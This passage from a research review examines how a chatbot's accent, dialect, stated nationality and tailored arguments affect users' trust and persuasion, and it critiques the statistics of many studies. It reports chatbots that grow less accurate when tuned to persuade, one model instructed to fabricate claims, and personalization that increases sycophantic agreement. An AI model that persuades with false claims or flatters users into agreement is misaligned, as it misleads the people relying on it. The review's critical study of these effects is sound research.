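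The teachers' questionnaire ratings of Phoenix's competence, manners and personality did not differ significantly by accent, but their drawings of Phoenix looked different. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British voice drew a piece of technology, while 12 of the 17 who heard one of the other two voices drew a person. Two groups assigned the African American voice got no sound and had to read the text, and five of the six teachers in those groups also drew technology.

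Ravi and colleagues argue that Phoenix's accent determined the role people expected it to play. In their case studies, teachers in a group given the British voice used Phoenix as a background tool and expected little of it. A group given the African American voice alternated between ignoring Phoenix and asking it to approve their work, as if it were a teacher. They called it "a bunch of thinking rocks" when it kept getting their list wrong after several corrections.

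That breakdown is weak evidence about accents, because a persistent error would annoy most people whatever the voice. The researchers chose one group per accent for the case studies, and a different member of the team supervised each accent. The drawings are also not fully independent, since teachers in the same group had shared a conversation. Because 24 of the teachers were White and only one was African American, the study compares accents rather than matched and unmatched users. Like the comments about an "actual AI", it suggests that for many listeners the neutral voice of a machine already has an accent, and that an assistant that departs from it may lead people to treat it as a person and expect more of it.

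### The right language without the local knowledge

Users who hear a familiar way of speaking may expect the speaker to know the place it comes from. Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails*, asked 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua to discuss issues such as abortion or genetically modified crops with Llama, Meta's language model. Everyone chatted in their native language for 10 to 15 rounds. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to present the range of views in their own country, some to one instructed to do the same for another country, and the rest to a one-sided chatbot that persistently argued against them.

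Participants could tag the chatbot's replies with labels such as "respectful" or "culturally unknowledgeable". Latin Americans were more likely than Americans to tag the chatbot meant to represent their own country as culturally unknowledgeable, and they used the "disrespectful" tag more often regardless of which chatbot they had (p = .043). A Brazilian complained that a reply about modified crops read like a school-leaving exam essay. A Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and their access to foreign markets. Both complaints are about substance, so changing the chatbot's dialect would not address them.

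The evidence for the title's claim about empathy is weaker. Among Americans, the researchers report a small indirect effect, in which a chatbot that presented several views made people feel more positive, and those who felt more positive showed more empathy for other cultures (b = 0.038). Among Latin Americans, the effect was 0.013 and not significant. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance (p is roughly .25). The effect among Americans also came from the chatbot that represented another country, so it isn't a benefit of matching.

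Comparing Americans with Latin Americans also does not isolate the effect of the cultural instructions, because Latin American participants may use negative tags more readily, or Llama may write worse Spanish and Portuguese than English. It would be most useful to compare Latin Americans whose chatbot represented their own country with those whose chatbot represented another. Still, using these participants' language and giving the chatbot cultural instructions were evidently not enough to make it seem familiar with the places where they lived.

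### When speaking like the user helps

African American English seems to suit spoken chatbots better than written ones. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 dialogues from settings such as healthcare and customer service, and had language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy African American English. Speakers of the dialect often rated the written versions below standard English, and De Timmerman and colleagues note that ratings fell as the dialect became denser. But listeners favoured spoken chatbots that combined an African American voice with subtle dialect features.

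The reason may be that text can only show pronunciation through odd spelling, and the heavy versions averaged more than three such spellings per turn. In speech, the accent conveys the identity and the words can stay almost standard. Finch and colleagues' participants rated prepared dialogues rather than talking to the chatbot themselves, so their preference doesn't show that anyone would follow its advice.

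Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM followed a similar principle in building a voice meant to read standard English with the sound of an educated African American woman. They first consulted 17 African American employees, who feared a caricature and asked to take part in every stage. One said, "give us representation, but don't give us too much representation". African American professionals recognized the finished voice as one of their own, while general American listeners mostly did not. Evidently, the intended listeners can recognize a cue that is too subtle for most outsiders to notice.

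Language models tend to use either too few or too many features of African American English. De Timmerman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, both small models from 2025, excerpts of real conversations in the dialect and asked for the next turn. The models used fewer of its features than the human speakers did. Models explicitly told to use the dialect make the opposite error. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated, from −2 to 2, how strongly they agreed that real and machine-written continuations of interviews had features of African American English. GPT-4o mini's text scored 1.18, while the speech of actual speakers scored 0.18.

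The researchers count this as a success, and most of their annotators did not find the machine's text mocking or offensive, which weighs against the angriest comments about Agent Blue. But one would also expect a caricature to seem more African American than African Americans do. One passage by another model, Mixtral, spelled "my" as "mah" and "I" as "ah" throughout, and an annotator agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that it made fun of how some Black Americans speak. Llama's imitations of tweets were the only set whose average rating fell on the mocking side, at 0.14.

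Black Americans surveyed for *My LLM might Mimic AAE* tended to prefer African American English in informal settings, and wanted to decide for themselves when an assistant uses it. Several of Basoah and colleagues' participants similarly thought the sociolect was fine for casual talk but wrong for answering factual questions. A sensible default would be standard English, with the dialect available to anyone who asks for it. However, none of these researchers tested whether people rely more on an assistant when they have chosen its dialect.

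Dialect is most likely to backfire when an assistant uses it unasked, writes it into every line and is answering a factual question. Agent Blue fits this description almost exactly. Dialect has a better chance as a light accent in a casual conversation, from an assistant that also knows the user's circumstances. Even then, the assistant may have to prove itself before people listen, where a standard speaker would not. Kühne and colleagues cite an experiment in which more native Arabic speakers complied with a robot when it spoke standard Arabic. When it spoke dialect, people complied more if its arguments were both knowledgeable and eloquent.

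## The same chatbot introduced as American or Chinese

Agent Blue spoke the user's sociolect but had no stated origin. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) instead varied the stated origin, telling American adults that the same chatbot came from the United States or from China.

In April 2026, the researchers recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed results from 403 people. Each person rated one of two statements, "Some government surveillance is necessary for national security" or "Social media makes people stupid", on a six-step scale from 0 to 100 with no neutral middle. They then read a paragraph about a new AI model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. Both versions used the same words to praise the model as state-of-the-art and a product of its country's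 innovation.

Participants next filled in a trust questionnaire and debated the statement with the chatbot for three rounds, writing at least ten words each time. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, instructed to move the participant towards the opposite view. Afterwards, participants rated the statement again and said how objective the chatbot had been.

The questionnaire measured human-like trust (the belief that a system is honest and cares about its users) separately from functionality trust (the belief that it does its job well). Participants had less human-like trust in ZhengheAI than in DiscoveryAI (d = 0.26, p = .009), but about the same functionality trust (p = .976). No group had a chatbot without a stated nationality, so the gap could come from distrust of a Chinese system, extra trust in an American one, or both.

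### How far people moved

Liu and colleagues reversed some of the ratings so that a higher score always meant a position closer to the chatbot's. The average rose 10.4 points, from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it (d = 0.59), but people were still, on average, on their original side. Some of the shift may not be persuasion, because everyone started on one side of the scale and ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them twice. The study had no group that rated the statement twice without a debate, which would have shown how much of the shift was drift.

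These averages combine both labels. The test of the difference between labels (F = 1.07, p = .30) implies shifts of roughly 9.5 points with one label and 11.3 with the other, but it doesn't show which label had the larger shift.

The final sample also had more people in the Chinese condition (222) than in the American one (181). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. The researchers had excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country. If more people forgot the American label, perhaps because it was less surprising, the two groups were no longer quite comparable. The exclusions also mean that the results apply to people who noticed the label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of people who read a text labelled as AI-generated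 reported that it had mentioned a source.

### What people wrote during the debate

Liu and colleagues also analysed all 1,209 messages from participants. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, rated each message's agreement with the statement from 0 to 100, without access to the label or the rest of the conversation. The researchers' regression coefficients imply the following movement towards the chatbot's position between the first message and the third.

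| Topic | American label | Chinese label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media | 21 points | 25 points |
| Government surveillance | 14 points | 14 points |

People conceded more slowly on surveillance than on social media, and two other ways of scoring the messages confirmed this. Whether the chatbot was introduced as American or Chinese made no significant difference. The apparent gap between the two introductions on social media is doubtful, because the article's equivalence tests of the same shift show a tiny difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.07). The shift measured in people's messages correlated only modestly with the change they reported themselves.

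Explicit concessions roughly tripled after the first round under both labels. Participants made slightly fewer counterarguments against the "Chinese" chatbot (d = −0.23), although Liu and colleagues had expected more. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Only 10 messages insulted the AI or its origin, 6 in the Chinese condition and 4 in the American one.

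The researchers measured emotion with software that estimates how angry, fearful, neutral or toxic a text is. At first it rated the social media debates as far more toxic, mostly because participants kept repeating the word "stupid" from the statement. When they replaced such words with neutral ones, about 90% of the difference between the topics disappeared. Messages to the "Chinese" chatbot were slightly angrier (d = 0.19), but this difference was not significant after correction either.

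### Which null results hold up

To find out which of the non-significant differences were evidence of little or no effect, Liu and colleagues used equivalence tests and Bayes factors.

An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of a chosen margin. If both are significant, researchers can reject effects at least as large as the margin, but not smaller ones. Liu and colleagues set their margin at 0.28 standard deviations in either direction, the smallest effect they had a good chance of detecting. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) proposes this choice when neither theory nor practice indicates which effects are too small to matter. The margin therefore reflects sample size more than any judgement about which effects are important.

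For attitude change, the margin is about 5 points on the 100-point scale, or half the average shift. The test was significant (p = .037), so the label probably didn't halve persuasion, but a 40% reduction would fall inside the margin. Even the gap in human-like trust, the only label effect the article treats as reliable, is smaller than 0.28. The study had about 200 people per group, while Lakens calculates that a study needs 1,713 per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.1 standard deviations.

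A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a value of 12 means that the data are 12 times as likely if the label has no effect as they are under an alternative in which it has one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favour "no effect" by 12 to 1. Liu and colleagues used an approximation that Faulkenberry (2018), in *Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, turned into a formula for published statistics. For a comparison of two groups, it is:

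Bayes factor ≈ √n × (1 + F/df)^(−n/2)

Here n is the number of people, F is the test statistic for the difference, and df is its error degrees of freedom, which is close to n. For attitude change, the formula gives 11.7 (F = 1.07, n = 403, df = 399), close to the reported 12.03. If two groups have identical averages, F is 0 and the formula gives its maximum for the full sample, √403, or about 20.1.

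| Difference between the labels in | Equivalence test | Bayes factor for no difference | Effects beyond ±0.28 ruled out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality trust | p = .003 | 20.07 | Yes |
| Self-reported attitude change | p = .037 | 12.03 | Yes |
| Movement in messages | p = .003 | 20.1 | Yes |
| Concessions | p = .010 | 18.4 | Yes |
| Toxicity | p = .005 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Fear | p = .042 | 11.5 | Yes |
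| Neutral tone | p = .003 | 20.1 | Yes |
| Perceived objectivity | p = .063 | 9.01 | No |
| Anger | p = .189 | 3.1 | No |
| Counterarguments | p = .304 | 1.5 | No |

In their discussion, Liu and colleagues describe counterarguing as equivalent across the labels, but their test was inconclusive. For perceived objectivity, the Bayes factor favours no difference, while the equivalence test narrowly fails to show equivalence. These results can differ because the methods test different things.

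Liu and colleagues call Bayes factors above 10 strong evidence, but on the scale Faulkenberry uses, values from 3 to 20 are only "positive" evidence. The choice of alternative hypothesis matters more than these labels. Harms and Lakens (2018) explain in *Making 'null effects' informative* that a Bayes factor supports one hypothesis only relative to another. The approximation compares "no effect" with an alternative in which effects of a whole standard deviation or more are quite plausible. One paragraph about a chatbot's origin is too small a change to expect effects that large. If the alternative is instead that effects are around 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, a rough calculation gives a Bayes factor for attitude change of about 1.5 rather than 12, which is very weak evidence.

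The same formula gives a Bayes factor of only about 1.5 in favour of the gap in human-like trust, even though the gap's p-value is .009. Anyone who takes these Bayes factors as strong evidence that the label did not affect persuasion should also accept that the evidence for its effect on trust is weak.

The results are least conclusive for surveillance, the political topic, where Liu and colleagues expected the label to matter most. The equivalence test for attitude change was not significant for either topic on its own. The Bayes factors in favor of no difference were 14.06 for social media and 3.52 for surveillance. If about half the participants debated each topic, the social media value is near the maximum possible for that sample size and indicates almost no gap between the labels, but the surveillance value implies a gap of about four points (p of about .10), in an unknown direction.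 The study is therefore decent evidence against a large effect of the label, but a modest one remains possible, especially in political debates.

### Collective narcissism

Liu and colleagues expected some Americans to resist a Chinese chatbot more than others would. They measured collective narcissism, which *Making Nations Great Again* describes as an inflated belief that one's group is exceptional and entitled, combined with a need for others to affirm it. One questionnaire item reads, "My national group deserves special treatment." Collective narcissism differs from in-group satisfaction, which here means ordinary satisfaction with one's country. According to *Collective Narcissism and In-Group Satisfaction Are Associated With Different Emotional Profiles*, collective narcissism is associated with distrust of out-groups and a tendency to see them as hostile, while in-group satisfaction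 is associated with seeing them as trustworthy.

People who scored higher on collective narcissism changed their attitudes less (p = .028), and this was about as true with one label as with the other. The interaction with the nationality label was close to zero (partial r = −.010), and the equivalence test ruled out correlations beyond ±.14. Liu and colleagues suggest that collective narcissism is a general barrier to persuasion, perhaps because people high in it defend their opinions against anyone.

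That is possible, but the researchers hadn't predicted the link, and it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in attitude change. By the formula above, the Bayes factor is about 1.7 in favour of *no* link. The evidence that there was no special resistance to the Chinese chatbot is stronger than the evidence for general resistance.

### Why less trust need not mean less persuasion

The trust gap was so small that it could hardly have changed persuasion much. In the experiment with Agent Blue, trust correlated with reliance at .26 to .39. If human-like trust affected persuasion about as strongly, a trust gap of 0.26 standard deviations would change persuasion by roughly 0.08 standard deviations, or between one and two points out of 100. An experiment would need about 2,500 people per label to detect that reliably. The results are therefore compatible with a link of ordinary strength between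 trust and persuasion.

A weak link also makes sense in a debate. Someone who hears that surveillance has stopped attacks, or that it discourages free speech, can judge the argument without knowing whether the speaker means well. Honesty matters more when users can't check a claim, as with a diagnosis or a news report. Participants doubted the "Chinese" chatbot's sincerity but not its competence, and competence may be all that people want from a debating partner.

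Timing probably matters too. Participants rated their trust after reading one paragraph, when they knew almost nothing about the chatbot except its nationality. They rated its objectivity at the end, after reading three of its replies, which were equally polite and fluent under both labels. The objectivity ratings did not differ significantly between the two labels.

Other research also finds that how people rate a speaker can differ from how they respond to what it says. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* found that people who knew advice came from an AI rated its author as less competent, but rated the advice no lower and were just as willing to follow it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, because they see little point in trying to persuade it. If so, users may not defend their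 views even against a chatbot they distrust.

Liu and colleagues tested whether trust predicted attitude change in each of the four combinations of label and topic. It did so only when a "Chinese" chatbot discussed surveillance. In that group, people with more functionality trust changed their attitudes more (β = .24), while people with more human-like trust changed theirs less (β = −.28). Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see a foreign AI as sincere see it as sincerely loyal to a rival country. They are right to present this as a hypothesis for future research, because the group had only about 100 people and opposite signs often appear when a regression includes two closely related ratings.

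Some descriptions of a chatbot do reduce its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced persuasion by 28%, or 0.22 standard deviations, and made people argue back more. One possible reason for the different results is that Americans feel less immediate hostility towards China than towards the other party, as Liu and colleagues suspect. Another is that DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people a specific reason to doubt the arguments, whereas the paragraph about ZhengheAI promoted the chatbot. But the two results may not conflict, since an effect of 0.22 falls within Liu's margin of error, and a study with 403 participants would fail to detect it about four times in ten.

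### A nationality without a culture

The experiment included only American participants and one rival country, China. The results might differ for a Russian or French chatbot, or for Chinese users talking to an American one. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports research that links Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT to national identity, and *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) connects the appeal of a domestic assistant in China to trust in institutions. Neither tests whether a Chinese system is more persuasive to users there.

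The researchers also assigned each participant a chatbot. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts a Chinese company can avoid its app, so a label could limit a chatbot's influence without making its arguments less persuasive. Assigned debates also differ from ordinary chatbot use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert arguments during ordinary use moved them by 0.034. Liu and colleagues conclude that origin labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence, but they tested only what happens once a debate has begun.

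Their topics did not directly set American interests against Chinese ones, as a debate about Taiwan or trade would. Even when the topic was surveillance, the chatbot argued for it with opponents and against it with supporters. A "Chinese" chatbot might seem self-serving when it argues for state surveillance and surprisingly candid when it argues against it, and averaging results across the two cases could hide both reactions.

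Most importantly for cultural matching, the chatbot's side of the conversation didn't reflect its label. Participants read about its origin only once, although the questionnaires repeated its name, and everyone debated the same polite American model. ZhengheAI never used a Chinese example, appealed to different values or defended a Chinese policy. Real systems can differ in what they say. *Guided Intelligence*, which tested China-linked models from ten companies, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official Chinese narratives from them.

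DiscoveryAI was also American in name only, and showed no more knowledge of its users' lives than ZhengheAI did. Melbourne Asia Review describes interviews with Chinese users, one of whom wanted an AI that understood both her society and its language. Such an assistant might persuade her more than one that merely came from her country.

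## Arguments tailored to a person's group or opinions

Message tailoring changes the argument to suit the person, unlike the "American" and "Chinese" chatbots, which made the same arguments under different labels. A campaigner who wants support for a carbon tax might tell a pensioner about the rebate and a student about rising seas. A language model can tailor its arguments to each user, and a culturally matched assistant would have plenty of information about the user to draw on.

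Early results suggested that models would be good at tailoring arguments to people. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes 2024 research by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or politics had more influence on them than unmatched messages did, including on how much they were willing to pay or donate. *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) cites debates organized by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with access to someone's personal details had 81.7% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing that person's agreement.

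That figure compares GPT-4 that had a profile of the user with a person, so it combines the benefit of the profile with the benefit of using GPT-4. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers have to compare an AI that has information about the user with one that is instructed just as strongly to persuade but has no such information.

### What a profile adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that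 had no persuasive conversation. This removes the effect of drift towards the middle of the scale, which could have inflated the shift in the nationality experiment.

The researchers tried three kinds of personalization. The simplest put the participant's first rating, and a written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The second trained the model further on conversations paired with such information and nine personal details, including age, gender and party. In the third, a separate "reward model" used all this information to predict which of several replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one.

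Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments, and other changes had considerably larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model without personal data, on commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
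| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, on open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, so post-training can matter eight times as much for persuasion as giving the model a profile of the user.

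The researchers varied the personal information separately from the instruction to persuade, so the experiments are good evidence about the effect of profiles. They are weaker evidence about tailoring in general, because a model without a profile can still adapt to what the user writes. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the added benefit of information that the conversation doesn't reveal. The experiments also took place in one country, and adapting an argument for a different culture might matter more than adapting it for a Conservative instead of a Labour voter.

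The effect of a profile is probably small because personalization helps only if the most persuasive argument differs from person to person. The number of checkable claims the model made was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points, so the effect of a profile is about as large as the increase associated with one or two more claims.

Some techniques based on psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences.

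### The cost in accuracy

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, another model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

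Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims in a conversation of about ten minutes, and 30% of them, nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation they tested contained roughly one inaccurate claim.

The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive (a difference of −0.73 points, p = .157). The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Developers could therefore give up some persuasive power to gain accuracy, though dishonest ones have little reason to.

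### The same argument, customized

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) kept the core argument nearly constant. In May 2024, GPT-4 argued against the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read one generic message. Others read one written by GPT-4 for someone with their characteristics and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, the method Liao's counselling chatbot used.

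The treatments generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale compared with control groups. The customized message had no clear advantage over the generic one. However, the experiments could only detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed an effect of 0.43, and their null result is compatible with the small positive result from the UK.

Argyle and colleagues checked whether only the presentation varied by having a model summarize the core argument of every message and conversation in one sentence. The summaries overlapped strongly across the treatments. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of customizing the same argument, but the overlap also means that GPT-4 rarely chose different arguments for different people, and choosing them is much of what campaigners mean by tailoring.

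Argyle and colleagues found conversation no more persuasive than a single message, but in the UK a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5. The results may differ because the later chatbots used their extra turns to supply more facts. Motivational interviewing, which supplied no new information, tended to be the weakest of Argyle and colleagues' four treatments.

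Participants moved towards the other side's position, but in most conditions they didn't come to see its supporters as more reasonable or more worthy of respect.

### Speaking as a fellow partisan

A model can also argue in the voice of the user's own political group. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, told GPT-4 to write as a Democrat or a Republican would, without naming the party. They showed 4,955 Americans messages for or against three statements about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations. Writing in the voice of the reader's party combines message tailoring with a little source matching, since both the style and the values mark the speaker as a member of the reader's group.

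Supporters of both parties read messages from both personas, so the comparison isolates the effect of matching message to reader reasonably well, even if one persona wrote better arguments. Among messages arguing for a statement, those in the voice of the reader's own party were on average 1.7 points more persuasive than those in the other party's voice (p = .112). Among messages arguing against a statement, the average difference was 0.6 points (p = .600). Neither difference was statistically significant, and messages in the voice of the reader's own party were also not significantly more persuasive than messages GPT-4 wrote without playing a role.

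There were two clear exceptions. A voice from the reader's own party helped by 4.3 points when the message argued that US elections are rigged, and by 3.7 when it argued against vaccine mandates. Both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The speaker's loyalties might matter more than usual for these positions because people who hold them often distrust official sources, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

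Participants identified the persona's party correctly only 46% of the time, so many of the matched messages won't have felt matched. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 may have reduced each party to a stereotype. A model that imitated partisans better might be more persuasive, or it might draw the same objections as Agent Blue.

### Appeals to moral values

Values are closer to what people usually mean by culture than party slogans are. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave 2,877 American adults a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They then randomly assigned about half to a six-exchange conversation with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights by appealing to the participant's strongest concerns. For example, someone who valued fairness might hear about unequal legal protection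 at work, and someone who valued authority might hear what medical associations recommend.

Afterwards, these participants felt warmer towards transgender people than people who had no conversation did, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. They also expressed more support for equal rights and more willingness to act, for example by signing a petition.

Crabtree and colleagues report that the effects faded within a week, which describes some outcomes better than others. In their most heavily adjusted analysis, the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7 and the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04 on its own scale. Neither remaining effect was significant. The estimate for support for equal rights barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.087, but it was no longer significant because more than half the participants had dropped out, which made every estimate less certain.

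The experiment can't show whether matching people's values had any effect, because nobody had a generic conversation on the same subject. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for indirect evidence in the transcripts, where conversations with a closer moral fit went along with larger changes. But a cooperative participant gives the model more to work with and may be easier to persuade anyway. The UK experiments found moral reframing less effective than a plain instruction to persuade, though on a different range of issues. Most of the change that Crabtree and colleagues measured may have come from the conversation itself.

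*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that Lin and colleagues looked back over three experiments on political persuasion and identified personalization as the most effective strategy. When they ran a fourth experiment that included a group whose chatbot did not personalize, they found no significant difference between that group and the one whose chatbot did.

### When tailoring gets in the way

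An argument tailored to the wrong person can be less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the recipient, appeals tailored to someone else, and generic appeals. The appeals tailored to someone else did worst in both studies. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study. An assistant that infers a user's culture from a surname or dialect will sometimes be wrong, so it could have the same problem.

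Tailoring can fail even when it is accurate. Yazan and colleagues had 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, a fictional city planning flood barriers, where experts recommended setting money aside for risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Participants then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which presented counterarguments and encouraged them to reconsider.

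For some participants, the assistant explained the counterarguments through analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them so. For some, it was warm, meaning it praised their questions and used emojis. This is the cleanest test of personal framing among these experiments because the counterarguments were identical for everyone.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only personal framing made the reduction 7.1 points smaller (p = .033), and adding only warmth made it 7.2 points smaller (p = .031). The assistant with both was about as effective as the plain one, with a non-significant difference of 3.6 points in favour of the plain version (p = .285).

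It is safer to conclude that personal framing brought no visible benefit than that it did harm. Both p-values are close to .05, the study had good power only for effects about a third larger than those it found, and the separate effects of framing and warmth were no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability. Harm would be plausible, because an analogy between flood barriers and, say, goalkeeping gives the user no information about the budget, and personal remarks in a cold tone may seem odd.

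Tailoring also did not detectably change how much people relied on the assistant. Depending on the version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Even the plain version turned most of them against the experts' advice on a subject they knew nothing about. However, participants had no stake in Harborview, and real residents might have held more firmly to that advice.

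*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for more tests of personalization and more samples from outside the West. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide both in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*. They had 813 people in China, most of them urban and nearly all college-educated, discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Every version of the chatbot improved attitudes. Versions that had only the user's demographics, or only the risks the user saw in the food, did no better than a generic one. The version that had both did better, mainly with people who already viewed the risks favourably. If that result is reliable, tailoring made supporters more enthusiastic but did little to persuade sceptics.

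### Agreement as a confound

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on answers that people in a religious region prefer. The assistant learns to use their idiom and examples, and also to express their views on marriage and schooling. If they trust it more than a standard assistant, the reason could be that its answers show knowledge of their culture, or that the answers agree with their opinions, which people everywhere like. A simple comparison of the two assistants can't separate these explanations.

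People who dissent from their own group could help separate the effect of cultural cues from the effect of agreement. A secular user in a religious region, for example, disagrees with the culturally typical answer. An experiment could include such users and vary cultural cues and agreement independently. None of the message-tailoring experiments described here did this, but Eder and colleagues did something similar with personality instead of culture.

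In one study, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with a chatbot based on GPT-5. The chatbot was either extroverted or introverted, and either for or against the proposal. Users trusted the chatbot more (standardized β = 0.22) and found it more competent (β = 0.19) when it shared their opinion. Sharing their personality had no such benefit, and introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did.

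Users also rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more persuasive, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. This is partly because someone who already supports space exploration has little room to become more supportive. Opinions may also have drifted towards the middle of the scale regardless of what the chatbot said, which can't be ruled out without a control group. Still, users' ratings of persuasiveness evidently reflected their approval more than how far the chatbot had influenced them.

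An assistant that agrees with its user on one subject could later use the resulting trust to change the user's mind on another. The experiment covered only one topic per person, so it can't show whether that works.

Agreement also differs from flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adapted to their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised them or stayed neutral.

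| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Adapts to user's opinion | Presents both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |

Agreement seemed most genuine when it came without praise. One participant thought the chatbot agreed because "I was making good points", although it had instructions to agree regardless. Several of those who got both agreement and praise recognized the chatbot as a yes-man. The interaction between agreement and praise was only just significant (p = .033), and participants barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the two tones 4.97 and 4.81 out of 7 for how complimentary they were. If the effect is real, sycophancy is less dangerous when users can spot it.

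Sun and Wang also report that the neutral, agreeing chatbot reinforced existing views most often, in 72.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. This is weak evidence because the figures count people whose views merely stayed the same, and a rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about .1.

Personal information can make a model more agreeable without any instruction to agree. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models user profiles, stored conversations or both. On average, the models did 61.7% worse on the researchers' measure of sycophantic bias than without this information. One part of the test used posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and checked whether the model sided with people who clearly were. Other models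 did the scoring and no real users took part, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Because any extra text might change an answer, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a comparison with neutral text of no personal relevance. Tests of cultural profiles need this control too.

Given this result, a developer who stores a user's religion so that an assistant can suggest suitable recipes may also make the assistant less likely to contradict that user about politics.

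### One percentage point among ten million users

Small effects can still involve many people. Suppose ten million people discuss a yes-or-no question with an assistant, and tailoring moves their opinions by one extra point on a 100-point scale, which is more than twice the average in the UK experiments.

An average shift of one point doesn't mean that 1% of people change their minds. Most of them move slightly and stay on the same side, and only those just short of the midpoint cross it. The number who cross is roughly:

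users × average shift in points × share of users at each point near the middle

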